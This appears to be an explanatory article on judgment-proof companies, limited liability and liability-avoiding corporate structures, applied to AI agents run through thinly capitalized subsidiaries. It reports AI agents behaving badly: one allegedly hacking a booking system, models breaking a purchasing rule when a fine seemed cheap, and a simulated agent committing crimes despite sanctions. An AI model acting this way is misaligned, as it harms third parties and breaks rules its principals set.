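# Judgment-Proof AI Companies and the Use of Corporate Structure to Avoid Liability

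## What makes a company judgment-proof

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay a court judgment in full because its insurance and the assets a creditor can reach total less than the damages it owes. An injured person can win the case and still go mostly unpaid. Lawyers and economists have studied the problem for decades in taxi fleets, chemical plants and oil shipping. It now also arises with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, because a firm can operate an agent through a company that owns almost nothing. The problem extends to companies that are run by software and have no human owner, and to proposals to let an AI system own property and be sued in its own name.

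Axios reported in August 2026, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that an Australian had asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. Agents could cause much larger losses than this. In a hypothetical case, a parent company, P, has $500 million and licenses an AI agent to S, a subsidiary that P owns. S has $200,000 and no insurance. While working for S, the agent causes a $10 million loss to a stranger who has never dealt with either company.

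### The claim against S

The stranger has a claim in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongs other than broken contracts. She will probably have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness), at least if judges see AI as socially useful. S uses the agent and did not make it, but a similar dispute over testing and monitoring seems likely. Suppose she wins and the court orders S to pay $10 million.

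The winner, not the court, then has to collect the money. California Courts' *How to collect a judgment* describes how. She can have the court summon S to answer questions about what it owns. She can get a writ of execution, which lets the sheriff take money from S's bank account. She can also record a lien against any land S has, have the sheriff empty its cash register, or collect from people who owe S money. Most judgments last ten years, and she can renew hers before it expires. But these tools reach only S's property, and S has $200,000. She collects that amount, less her costs, and $9.8 million stays unpaid.

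P's assets are fifty times the loss, so she turns to P next. Suppose S is a Delaware limited liability company (LLC) and P is its only member, or owner. The Delaware Code's *§ 18-303. Liability to third parties* (2023) makes an LLC's debts, "whether arising in contract, tort or otherwise", the LLC's alone, and nobody owes them "solely by reason of being a member". That usually ends her claim against P. The word "solely" allows exceptions, however. P can still owe damages for its own carelessness, and courts sometimes make owners pay a company's debts through veil piercing, which the California Corporations Code's *Corporations Code section 17703.04* includes under the name alter ego liability.

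P did not have to give S even the $200,000. The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* requires the certificate that forms an LLC to state only a name, a registered office and an agent for receiving legal papers, not any sum of money.

The stranger may not get all of the $200,000 either. Capital is what owners put into a company and leave there, and S may have very little if it runs on loans. Suppose a bank supplied $150,000 of the $200,000 and became a secured creditor by taking a security interest, a right to S's property if S fails to repay. Suppliers with $100,000 in unpaid bills are unsecured creditors, who have only S's promise to pay. Hansmann and Kraakman's *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) explains that in bankruptcy, tort victims come after secured creditors and share what remains with unsecured creditors in proportion to their claims.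 The bank takes its $150,000. That leaves $50,000 for $10.1 million of claims, and the stranger gets about $49,500, or half a cent on the dollar.

### Two pools of assets

The legal boundary between a company's assets and its owners' has ordinary commercial uses. *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 2000) describes a legal entity as able to make contracts through its managers and backing them with its own pool of assets, at least partly separate from those of its owners and managers. This requires a rule for which creditors can claim from each pool, and in what order. Hansmann and Kraakman call this asset partitioning, and it works in two directions.

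If P is the company in trouble, its lenders cannot take S's $200,000 directly, because S's creditors have first claim on it. P's lenders can at most take over P's ownership of S, which gives them whatever is left once S has paid its debts. This is called affirmative asset partitioning, which *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2006) later renamed entity shielding. It helps the stranger a little, since it keeps P's lenders away from the only money she can reach.

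If S is the company in trouble, its creditors cannot touch P's $500 million. Hansmann and Kraakman call this protection of the owner's assets defensive asset partitioning, later called owner shielding. Its strongest form is limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose what they invested in it but do not owe its debts.

Hansmann and Kraakman think protecting a company's assets from its owners' personal creditors matters more than limited liability, which gets most of the discussion, because people could never arrange that protection by contract. Each owner would have to persuade every personal creditor to give up claims on the company's assets. Doing so would raise that owner's borrowing costs for the benefit of all the other owners, so each would be tempted not to do it. Limited liability is easier to create by contract. England had nearly a thousand joint stock companies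 by 1844, some with thousands of shareholders, although manufacturers could not generally incorporate with limited liability until 1855. Many of these companies wrote clauses into their contracts that limited creditors to company assets, and the courts eventually accepted the practice, at least in part.

Such a clause binds only people who sign it, and the stranger signed nothing. P therefore needs a rule of law to keep her from reaching its $500 million, and that rule has to be justified on grounds other than consent. Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that good grounds exist. They call limited liability in tort "a doctrine of very dubious efficiency" and suspect that it is a historical accident, because torts big enough to bankrupt a corporation were rare while corporate law was taking shape.

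Legislatures have tried other rules. From 1849 to 1931, California held shareholders liable for a corporation's unpaid debts in proportion to their stakes. Under that rule P, as sole owner of S, would have owed the whole $9.8 million. Many American banks once operated under double liability, which meant that shareholders could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. If P held S stock with a face value of $200,000, it would have owed another $200,000 under that rule, leaving $9.6 million unpaid.

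### Why owners have limited liability

*Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) gives the standard defence of limited liability. It starts with a large public corporation that has professional managers and thousands of shareholders, which is nothing like S.

Someone who pays $100 for stock in such a company can lose at most $100. With so little at stake, she can reasonably leave the managers alone most of the time and ignore the other shareholders. If owners had unlimited liability, she would want rich co-owners to help pay the company's debts, and would have to watch for any who sold their shares to poorer investors or moved their money elsewhere.

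Without limited liability, shares would also be harder to trade. Creditors would pursue the wealthiest shareholders first, so the same share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, and it could not have a single market price. Takeovers would also be harder, which would remove some of the pressure on managers to run the firm well.

Limited liability also makes diversification safer. An investor who spreads her savings over fifty companies can absorb the failure of one. Under unlimited liability, the failure of any one could cost her everything she has, so she would be safer holding very few. Managers, knowing this, would turn down risky projects that were worth doing.

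Limited liability moves some of a company's losses onto its creditors, and Easterbrook and Fischel argue that most creditors charge for bearing that risk. A bank that expects to recover nothing on one loan in twenty can break even by adding about 5.3 percentage points to the interest rate on the rest. It can also refuse to lend, or insist on a guarantee from the owner, as lenders to small companies commonly do. The bank that lent to S could well hold P's guarantee, which would give it a claim on the $500 million that the stranger cannot reach. Such lenders are called voluntary creditors because they chose to deal with the company and set their terms.

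The stranger is an involuntary creditor, someone owed money without having agreed to deal with the debtor. She had no chance to charge interest, ask for a guarantee or walk away. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that this is a real drawback of limited liability. The line between voluntary and involuntary creditors is blurry, though. They count employees and consumers as voluntary, which seems too broad for a customer who clicked through S's terms of service. They also concede that someone who sells a firm a chair on thirty days' credit will not study its finances.

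Easterbrook and Fischel think critics exaggerate the harm judgment-proof companies cause, because companies have reasons to buy liability insurance for more than their assets are worth. Shareholders can spread their money across many companies, but managers each have one job and don't want to lose it in a bankruptcy. Once a company buys a policy, the insurer becomes a creditor that charges for risk.

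That argument is weakest for a company like S, as they point out. If S's managers also work for P, they keep their positions when S fails, and P can set up a new subsidiary with the same people. The other arguments are also weaker here. S has one owner, which presumably knows what S is doing, and nobody trades S's shares. If P had to pay the $9.8 million, P's own shareholders would still lose no more than they had invested. *External and Internal Asset Partitioning* (Hansmann and Squire, 2016) compares the boundary between a firm and its investors with the boundaries inside a corporate group, and finds that the internal ones have fewer potential benefits and often greater drawbacks.

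There are still reasons to separate P and S. Subsidiaries can bring tax advantages, help with regulation, and spare creditors some work. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a company that owns both hotels and oil fields. If each business has its own corporation, a linen supplier can assess the hotels' credit without learning about oil. This works better when the businesses are more distinct. It would help P little if S's only business were running P's agent, since anyone lending to S would have to understand P's product anyway.

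Easterbrook and Fischel's taxi example is harder to answer. If courts always made a parent pay for its subsidiaries, a fleet owner with each cab in a separate company would risk the whole fleet in every accident, while an independent one-cab firm would risk only one cab. The independents would have lower costs and would win business from larger firms, which are more likely to carry good insurance. Something similar could happen with software. If owning subsidiary S makes parent P liable, P could instead license the agent to an unrelated company with $200,000, and the injured stranger would be no better off.

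### Four situations under one name

Shavell (1986), *The Judgment Proof Problem*, uses the term for anyone who cannot pay in full what they legally owe, and works out how such defendants come to take too little care. Its examples include a person with $30,000 who owes $100,000, and an electric utility with $100 million whose nuclear plant could do billions of dollars of damage. Economists still use the term this way; Pommey (2026) applies it to firms that cannot afford a regulator's penalties. The definition depends only on the shortfall, which can arise in very different ways.

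| Situation | Assets in reach | Loss | Unpaid | Who stands behind the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S is simply poor | $200,000 | $10 million | $9.8 million | A founder with little else |
| P arranged for S to be poor | $200,000 | $10 million | $9.8 million | P, with $500 million |
| S has no owner | $200,000 | $10 million | $9.8 million | Nobody |
| P itself causes a huge loss | $500 million | $3 billion | $2.5 billion | P's shareholders |

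In the first row, a founder has put her savings into S and licensed the agent from P as any customer might. Removing her limited liability would add little to what the stranger could recover because, as Hansmann and Kraakman noted in 1991, personal bankruptcy would then set the limit. P is only a supplier, so the stranger can recover from it only by proving that P itself did something wrong. Insurance bought before the accident would have helped the stranger far more than any rule about owners' liability.

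A subsidiary, S, that its parent, P, keeps poor on purpose can have the same accounts as one that is honestly poor. The difference is that P decided how little S would hold and can take S's profits out as dividends or licence fees. Schwarcz's *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* describes the effect on a creditor, who keeps the legal right to the money but loses some or all of the practical ability to collect it. Writing in 1999, Schwarcz doubted that such arrangements would spread, while the law professor Lynn LoPucki thought they were already spreading. These arrangements are hard to distinguish from honest poverty, because a subsidiary with $200,000 may just be a new venture that its parent has not finished funding.

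Nonprofit corporations and charitable trusts have managers and beneficiaries but no owners in the usual sense. Hansmann and colleagues class them as the entities whose assets the law shields most completely from outside creditors. If P gave up its membership and S carried on with the agent making the decisions, S would also have no owner, and it might have no human managers either. Veil piercing makes owners liable for a company's debts, so the stranger would have no current owner to pursue, even if P had taken years of profit out of S before leaving.

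In the last row, P runs the agent itself, the loss is $3 billion, and P hands over all it has, so nobody has hidden anything. The unpaid part is about 250 times what S left unpaid, and ignoring the boundary between P and S would add $200,000 at most. Hansmann and Kraakman warned in 1991 that claims from oil spills and toxic releases could exceed the net worth of very large corporations. The only private money left is the personal wealth of P's shareholders, and here the arguments for limited liability based on monitoring, trading and diversification are strongest. Hansmann and Kraakman think that charging shareholders in proportion to their stakes, as California once did, would answer even these arguments. A holder of 1 percent of P would then owe $25 million, regardless of the other shareholders' wealth.

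## How thin capital weakens the incentive to prevent harm

S has little money to lose, so it also has little financial reason to prevent accidents. Shavell modeled this effect mathematically, and later writers have extended and partly corrected his model.

### The decision to take care

Let L be the loss if an accident happens, and A the assets S could lose in a lawsuit. S can spend x on care, such as testing its agent, and p(x) is the resulting probability of an accident. Spending more lowers this probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before.

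The total cost to society is x + p(x)L, where x is the money spent on care and p(x)L is the expected loss, the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. The best level of care, x*, minimizes this total. At x*, the last dollar spent on care reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, so −p′(x*)L = 1, where p′ is the rate at which the probability changes as spending rises.

Suppose S is strictly liable, so it owes L after any accident it causes. If its assets A are at least L, its own costs are also x + p(x)L, and it chooses x* out of self-interest. If A is less than L, S can lose only A, so it minimizes x + p(x)A. It stops spending where −p′(x)A = 1, which is less than x*. The less S owns, the less it spends, and with few enough assets it spends nothing.

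*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart 2012) uses a simpler version in which a firm either takes care or doesn't. Suppose a year of testing costs S $50,000 and cuts the chance of the $10 million loss from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The expected loss falls from $100,000 to $10,000, so the test prevents $90,000 of harm for $50,000. But S has only $200,000 to lose, so its expected payment falls only from $2,000 to $200. Testing would therefore save S $1,800 and leave it $48,200 worse off overall.

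In this version, a firm takes care if its assets are at least the cost of care divided by the reduction in the probability of harm. For S, that threshold is $50,000 / 0.009, or about $5.56 million, nearly 28 times what it has. A company with $6 million would therefore have good reason to test, even though it could not pay the stranger the full $10 million.

### Strict liability and negligence

The stranger will probably have to prove negligence. If the courts treat the $50,000 test as reasonable care, S owes nothing for an accident that happens after it has tested. Testing then removes all of its $2,000 expected payment instead of $1,800 of it, and the threshold becomes $50,000 / 0.01, or $5 million.

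The two thresholds are close because the test removes nine-tenths of the risk. If the test cut the chance of an accident only to 0.4 percent, it would still be worth buying, since it would prevent $60,000 of expected harm. S would then need $8.33 million to have an incentive to test under strict liability, but still only $5 million under negligence. Shavell concludes that when defendants are poor, the incentive to take care weakens less under negligence than under strict liability, because taking care frees them from negligence liability altogether.

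That advantage depends on courts being able to determine what reasonable care is and whether S took it, which may be hard with a new kind of software. Under a negligence rule, the stranger also gets nothing if S tested and the accident happened anyway, however rich S is. And at $200,000 the choice of rule makes no difference to S's behaviour, because $1,800 and $2,000 are both far below $50,000.

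### How much S does, and whether it insures

Thin capital also encourages S to run the agent even when the agent isn't worth running. With testing, the agent costs society $60,000 a year, $50,000 for the test and $10,000 in expected losses, so it is worth running only if it earns more than $60,000 after other expenses. S skips the test and expects to pay only $2,000 toward losses, so it will run the agent if it earns more than $2,000 after other expenses. If the agent earns $30,000, then on average S keeps $28,000 and strangers bear $98,000 in unpaid losses.

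A negligence rule does not fully solve this problem, even for rich companies. A company that tests can ignore the remaining $10,000 of expected harm because it will not have to pay for it. Shavell notes that safety regulation has the same gap, since a company that meets the standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

Insurance could make S pay for the losses that exceed its assets, but S has little reason to buy it. If S skips testing, an insurer would have to charge at least $100,000 a year to cover the full $10 million. S would spend half its assets to guard against a 1 percent chance of losing all of them. About 98 percent of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the stranger. In Shavell's model, a company that cares only about average outcomes never buys such a policy, and one that dislikes risk buys it only once its assets pass a critical level.

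Insurance would also affect how much care S takes. An insurer that could check S's testing might charge $10,000 with the test and $100,000 without it, and S would then spend $50,000 on the test to save $90,000 in premiums. If the insurer couldn't check, a fully insured S would gain nothing by testing. For this reason, Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance can either increase or reduce care.

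### What the model assumes

Shavell proves that a company takes too little care if it minimizes its own costs, knows the odds of harm, is always sued for harm it causes, cannot change the amount of its assets, and does not reduce them by spending on care. The proof doesn't show that real companies meet these conditions, and some of the conditions matter much more than others for a company like S.

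The assumption about the cost of care matters little here. Driving attentively doesn't cost a driver money, but S has to pay its testers. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson 2002) builds on a 1990 model by T. R. Beard in which care and damages are paid from the same money. S then minimizes x + p(x)(A − x). Each dollar of care effectively costs S only 1 − p(x) dollars, because if an accident happens the stranger would have taken that dollar anyway.

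This discount can lead a company to spend more than x*, apparently contrary to Shavell's result. For S, though, the discount on a $50,000 test is only $50, and the threshold falls only from about $5.56 million to $5.55 million. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) finds that such overspending begins only when a company's assets are fairly large compared with the harm. Very poor companies still spend too little, and may spend even less than Shavell's model predicts, because they cannot spend money they don't have.

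Economists disagree about which liability rule works better when care costs money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability leads to more care, while Miceli and Segerson find that negligence produces the right amount of care over a wider range of assets. Both findings could be true, since some of the extra care under strict liability may not be worth its cost. In S's case, negligence keeps a small advantage, with a threshold of $5 million.

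The effect of the care matters much more. In Shavell's model, care makes accidents less likely but not less severe. S could also limit the damage, for example by making its agent stop for human approval after a certain number of transactions. Suppose this control costs $50,000 a year, leaves the chance of an accident at 1 percent, and cuts the loss from $10 million to $1 million. It prevents $90,000 of expected harm, as much as the test does. But S gains nothing from it, because S would lose its $200,000 in an accident of either size.

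*Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) shows that companies either buy the right amount of this sort of care and stay able to pay, or buy none. Under strict liability, S would need $6 million before the approval control made sense. A company with moderate assets that can buy both kinds of care may skip the control, which limits the harm an accident does, and then overspend on avoiding accidents. A regulator that looked only at its testing budget could think the company unusually careful.

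Assuming that victims always sue overstates S's incentive to prevent harm. Miceli and Segerson add legal costs to the model and find that a company takes no care if its assets don't exceed what the two sides would spend on a trial, because nobody will bother to sue it. If a trial over S's testing cost each side $100,000, victims would have nothing left to win, and S would lose even its $1,800 incentive to test.

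Victims may also be unable to find out who harmed them, which is a current concern with AI agents that act under borrowed names or through other agents. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue that economists should distinguish this problem from inability to pay. Difficulty tracing harm affects rich companies too. Suppose P ran the agent itself and victims could trace only half of its accidents. The test would be worth $45,000 to P, so P would skip it despite having $500 million. Doubling the damages in the cases that victims do trace would restore P's incentive but would not affect S's, because S already loses everything it has.

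Finally, Shavell takes A as given, although P decides how much money S holds. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) instead lets firms choose their own assets and scale. P has a financial reason to keep S poor. If P ran the agent itself under strict liability, it would expect to spend $60,000 a year, with $50,000 going to the test and $10,000 to damages. Running the agent through S without the test costs $2,000, so P gains $58,000 a year, while strangers lose $98,000.

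### People do more than the model predicts

A cost-minimizing company would spend nothing on preventing harm to others if it faced no liability. Angelova and colleagues tested this on students in Jena, Germany. Each student started with 40 tokens, earned by doing arithmetic, and could pay one token per round to cut the chance of an accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. An accident wiped out another student's money. With no liability, theory predicted that nobody would pay, but students paid 52 percent of the time. They paid 67 percent of the time under strict liability and 71 percent under negligence, while theory predicted 100 percent under both.

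The experiment also varied whether the victim's loss exceeded what the injurer could pay, and found no significant effect. This is limited evidence against Shavell because no student was in S's position, with far too little to lose. Under strict liability, a student needed only 25 tokens at stake for care to be worthwhile, and all of them had more.

The students were willing to pay even when they faced no liability. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020), another laboratory experiment, found that people spent substantially more on preventing accidents when they would owe damages than when they would owe a fine of the same size. People seem to respond to something besides their expected costs, perhaps concern for the victim. A thinly capitalized company with human managers may therefore be somewhat safer than its balance sheet suggests, although experiments in which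 students risk a few euros are weak evidence of how much safer.

### When an AI makes the decision

Human managers also have their jobs and reputations to lose. Employees who carelessly injure someone can owe damages personally, even if they were acting for their employer. Shavell adds that the threat of prison may deter people who would take risks if only their assets were at stake. If an AI agent decides whether S buys the test, none of these threats applies to the decision-maker. A criminal fine on S would add little deterrence, since it would come out of the same $200,000.

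P's employees may still face such threats for how they set the agent up. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think this is not enough, because people often cannot predict what an agent will do, and watching every decision would defeat the purpose of using one. They want the law to give AI agents incentives directly, through companies that humans own and AIs run. They argue that an agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. If its company has to pay damages, the agent has less of both, so a competent agent will take precautions even if it isn't conscious and doesn't care about the law.

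If the AI agent running S responds to liability in a perfectly rational way, it would behave like the company in Shavell's model and decline to spend $50,000 to save $1,800. Liability deters such an agent only up to the value of the assets it controls, so the argument that liability will deter AI agents works for well-funded AI companies but fails for thinly capitalized ones. The argument also assumes that the agent's goals extend far enough into the future for a judgment to affect them. An agent with a single task to finish this week loses nothing if a court empties S's account in two years.

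Arbel and colleagues also expect competition to eliminate badly run AI companies because they will squander their resources. But when accidents are rare, competition could instead favor companies that don't test. If S doesn't test, it saves $50,000 every year until it has an accident, which happens about once a century. A competitor that tests has to earn that $50,000 some other way.

The evidence is mixed on whether today's AI agents respond to expected losses at all. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for a simulated company. An environmental rule required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed every time. The study then added that audits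 were unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, which made breaking the rule cheaper on average.

Five models still obeyed every time. The other seven obeyed less often, and the compliance of Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 percent to 34 percent. Mentioning a small penalty had led these models to treat the fine as a price for breaking the rule, an effect economists have also seen in people. But these models didn't reliably minimize costs either. When the wording made the rule optional and the fine was large and likely, so that obeying was clearly cheaper, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed only 18 percent of the time. Across all conditions, average compliance ranged from 43.5 percent for one model to 89.5 percent for another, and the developers' descriptions of their training did not predict which models would comply more.

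Simulations of groups of agents provide even less evidence that deterrence works. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a 2026 study of language models, used a game in which four players choose how much to put into a shared pot.

In human groups, letting players punish each other raises contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens out of twenty. The study found no such gain among AI agents, whose contributions fell slightly at every model size tested. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. It had been instructed to create conflict, and it reasoned that being reported was more conflict. This is only one agent with unusual instructions, but it shows how punishment can fail when it doesn't interfere with the agent's goal.

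The objective someone writes for the agent therefore matters at least as much as the penalty. *Law in Silico* (2025) simulates a legal system and instructs the AI running a company that its "sole mission" is to maximize the company's capital and long-term profitability. An agent that followed such an instruction at S would skip the test. P could instead tell the agent to count every dollar of harm to strangers as a dollar of cost. The agent would then value the test at $90,000 and buy it, even with only $200,000 in the account.

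Writing that instruction would cost P $48,200 a year, and because liability stops at S, P has no financial reason to write it. P might write it anyway out of decency or concern for its reputation, and the developer might have trained the model to follow safety rules whatever the cost. The five models that ignored the small fine are some evidence that such training can work. A court or regulator would have to test P's model to find out whether it had worked there, and repeat the test whenever P replaced the model or changed its instructions.

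## How companies are arranged to keep assets from injured people

P decides how its agent behaves, which company runs the agent, which company owns the valuable property, and how money moves between the two companies. These choices largely determine what the stranger can collect. The common arrangements all have ordinary business uses, so a reviewer has to read the contracts, accounts and public filings to tell what a particular one is used for.

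### Keeping the property in another company

P has used the simplest arrangement, which is to put the risky work in a subsidiary, S, that has only $200,000. P's published accounts may not show S's finances separately, because parent companies usually combine their subsidiaries' figures with their own. A reader would see a single business with about $500 million. The useful documents are S's balance sheet, its insurance policy, and the contract showing that S operates the agent.

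Suppose S does well and buys $5 million of servers. The stranger could have the sheriff seize and sell them. To prevent that, P can set up a sister company, T, which borrows $5 million, buys the servers from S and rents them back to it. S then pays the $5 million to P as a dividend. S still uses the same machines, but its assets are back to $200,000.

LoPucki, in *The essential structure of judgment proofing* (1998), argues that substantially all judgment proofing consists of an operating entity, like S, and an owning entity, like T, joined by a contract. The law makes an employer liable when an employee carelessly hurts someone, but no general rule requires the employer to own anything. T will typically guarantee some of S's contract debts so that S can stay in business, but the guarantee leaves out injury claims. A guarantee that protects only the bank and the landlord is therefore a warning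 sign of judgment proofing.

Suppose company S sells its servers to a sister company, T, for $5 million, leases them back, and pays out the $5 million as a dividend. The lease is easy to spot, but the dividend matters more. Schwarcz points out that a sale at a fair price only replaces one asset with another. Until S pays the dividend, a person it has injured can take the $5 million from its bank account more easily than she could have sold the servers. A reviewer who finds a lease from a sister company should therefore ask how much the company received for the property and where that money is now.

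### Borrowing against everything

A company can also keep its property and borrow against it, since a secured lender is paid before an injured person. LoPucki points out in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that the loan doesn't have to equal the property's full value. Property worth $100 on the open market might fetch only $70 at a sheriff's sale, so a $75 mortgage can be enough to leave the victim with nothing. The owners can then buy the property back through a new company, often with the lender's help, while the judgment remains against the old one.

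LoPucki thinks this became much more common after American states adopted a uniform law in the 1960s that made it easy to pledge nearly everything a business owns as collateral. The share of bankruptcy liquidations that paid unsecured creditors anything fell to 20 percent by 1976 and 5 percent by 1991–92. Those figures don't show how many debtors planned it, since a failed business may have nothing left.

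Lenders usually file a public notice (a financing statement) that names the borrower and describes the property securing the loan. It matters whether the lender belongs to the same group as the borrower, because if P puts its $200,000 into S as a secured loan instead of as capital, P ranks ahead of the stranger and could take all of it back. But courts sometimes rank an owner's loan below other claims.

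Borrowing brings in cash as well as debt, so a reviewer needs to trace what happens to the cash. LoPucki described New York's Rockefeller Center as judgment-proof because it carried a mortgage of about $1.3 billion and appraisers had valued the property at $1.25 billion. Schwarcz replied that the owners had received $1.3 billion in exchange for the mortgage, which left their net worth unchanged. A loan hurts future victims when the borrower pays the proceeds to its owners or loses them.

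### Sending profits to the parent

A profitable subsidiary will become able to pay for accidents unless someone takes the profits out. According to White's *Corporate judgment proofing* (1998), the most obvious ownership strategy is to create the liability in a thinly capitalized subsidiary and move the profits to its parent.

Suppose S earns $3 million a year before paying P for the agent. If P sets the licence fee at $2.95 million a year, it collects $29.5 million over ten years, almost three times the stranger's loss. S keeps $50,000 a year, which it can pay out as a dividend. The fee is harder to challenge than the dividend because S gets the use of the agent in return, and because company law restricts dividends from insolvent companies.

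A parent company can take profit out of a subsidiary by overcharging it for services. If outside customers pay the parent less than half as much for the same service, most of the subsidiary's fee is really profit. Other signs that a parent is taking out profit include a fee that rises whenever the subsidiary has a good year, management charges with no record of any work, and a bank arrangement that moves the subsidiary's balance to the parent every night. Courts can sometimes order a parent to return such payments.

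### Captive insurers and offshore companies

A captive insurer is an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Large companies use captives for legitimate reasons, and many captives buy cover from outside insurers for large losses. But if S shows a $10 million policy from a captive that has $1 million and no outside cover, the policy is worth at most $1 million to the stranger. The captive's accounts would show its assets, its outside cover, and whether it has lent its reserves back to P.

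Moving property abroad makes collection slower and more expensive. A judgment from one American state is enforceable in the others, but LoPucki notes that a foreign country may make the winner prove her case again. T doesn't owe the stranger anything wherever it is located, but if it is offshore, she would also have to sue abroad to try to recover what S transferred to it. Transfer agreements, patent office records and royalty payments can show that a group has moved its patents offshore.

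White considers foreign havens irrelevant to corporate liability and mainly useful to individuals, who might put their savings in a Cook Islands trust. That seems right for a company whose factories and customers are in the United States, but it is less clear for one whose main assets are patents and software.

### The argument over how common this is

LoPucki predicted in a 1996 article that these techniques would spread until the liability system stopped working. He compared the system to a poker game in which players can win without betting anything, and warned, "Soon no one will have significant chips in the pot." Computers had made it cheap to keep the records that separate companies require. Once some large businesses took advantage of this, competition would push others to do the same. In the extreme case, Exxon could sell everything it owned to investors, rent it back, pay the proceeds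 to its shareholders and go on selling oil.

White, a law professor at the University of Michigan, tested LoPucki's claim against Compustat, a database of the accounts of almost all American public companies. If the claim was right, companies should have been taking on more secured debt, holding fewer assets for each dollar they owed, and buying less insurance. According to Schwarcz's summary of the results, none of this happened between 1981 and 1995. The number of companies with significant secured debt was falling. The median company continued to hold about $1.75 of assets per dollar of liabilities, and insurance didn't change significantly.

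The data are good evidence against a general collapse but not much evidence about companies like S. Compustat combines parents with their subsidiaries, so moving property from S to T would not change the figures. To fill this gap, White looked at 22 randomly chosen companies in risky businesses and found no significant trend toward more subsidiaries. That sample is small, and P needs only one subsidiary. A company's listed liabilities also leave out most future accidents, so a ratio of 1.75 doesn't show that the company could pay for a large one.

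Schwarcz objected that judgment proofing usually costs more than it saves. Suppose an unrelated leasing firm, instead of T, buys S's $5 million of servers. S can save at most $5 million, because that is all the stranger could have taken. The leasing firm has to worry that S will stop paying rent, and that the stranger will sue the firm for the whole $10 million because it is the only party with money. It may therefore demand more than S could gain. S would also owe tax on any profit from the sale. In the Exxon example, Schwarcz doubted that investors would pay much for the right to collect rent from a company with no assets.

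This argument works much less well inside a corporate group, as Schwarcz acknowledges. If P owns both companies, T doesn't need to be paid for taking part. Under American tax law, companies with at least 80 percent common ownership can often defer the tax on a sale between them. Psychological experiments suggest that people gamble more readily to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so P may also be more willing to take legal risks.

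Schwarcz still expects no increase in judgment proofing within groups, because the techniques are old, the law already punishes some of them, and White's figures were stable. But stable figures can't show whether the existing level is high or low, and Schwarcz's conclusion that it will remain acceptable assumes that it already is. Mooney, in *Judgment proofing, bankruptcy policy, and the dark side of tort liability*, agreed with Schwarcz that existing law could deal with the problem.

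One of White's main arguments is that lenders force large businesses to keep some assets unpledged, and that accident victims can reach these assets too. LoPucki had already answered that a business can keep them in the owning entity, where a guarantee gives lenders a claim on them but victims cannot reach them. The law could stop this only by treating the two entities as one, and LoPucki doubts that courts can find a principle for deciding which companies to combine, since every business depends on others. In the same article, LoPucki concedes that there was "an almost complete lack of probative empirical evidence" on the question.

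The prediction about large public companies looks too strong. But the two sides are closer than their articles' titles suggest on parent companies that keep a subsidiary short of assets. They mostly disagree about whether courts will stop the practice.

### Evidence from hazardous industries

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Ringleb and Wiggins looked across whole industries for signs that companies were avoiding liability. They studied harms such as cancers that appear many years after exposure, when a small company may already have closed. Using workers' exposure to dangerous substances as a measure of likely future claims, they compared the growth in small firms in more and less hazardous industries. They estimated that the incentive to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly 20 percent between 1967 and 1980.

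The effect is large, but the method can't show why any particular firm was small. Some could have been honest newcomers, and hazardous industries may have differed from safer ones in other ways that favoured small firms.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) provides more direct evidence. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts made it easier than others to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. The Supreme Court then rejected the easier standard in *United States v. Bestfoods*, which gave parents in those courts' regions the protection that parents elsewhere already had. Akey and Appel compared how pollution changed in the two groups. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected both groups equally.

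Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent at subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection, relative to other subsidiaries. Akey and Appel found no sign that the subsidiaries were producing more or that groups had moved work between plants. The subsidiaries had invested less in controlling pollution, and the increase came mainly from the less solvent ones. This closely matches Shavell's prediction that companies with less to lose spend less on care.

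The study's evidence of cause and effect is convincing because a court changed the rule for reasons unrelated to any one plant. It doesn't show how often parent companies set up subsidiaries with few assets. The effect is also much smaller than in the example of S, which gives up its safety test completely. Industrial plants face permit requirements and inspections as well as lawsuits, and many of the subsidiaries presumably had substantial assets.

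Other findings are harder to interpret. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each added layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with a 39 percent increase in the degree of toxic emissions. Added layers might lead companies to pollute more, or companies might put their dirtiest work under more layers, in which case total pollution could stay the same. By contrast, Listokin (2008) found that firms with high exposure to injury claims have unusually little secured debt, which is evidence against the idea that companies borrow to keep assets from victims. The finding is less relevant to sister companies and leases, which LoPucki considered the usual method for large businesses.

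### Splitting an AI business

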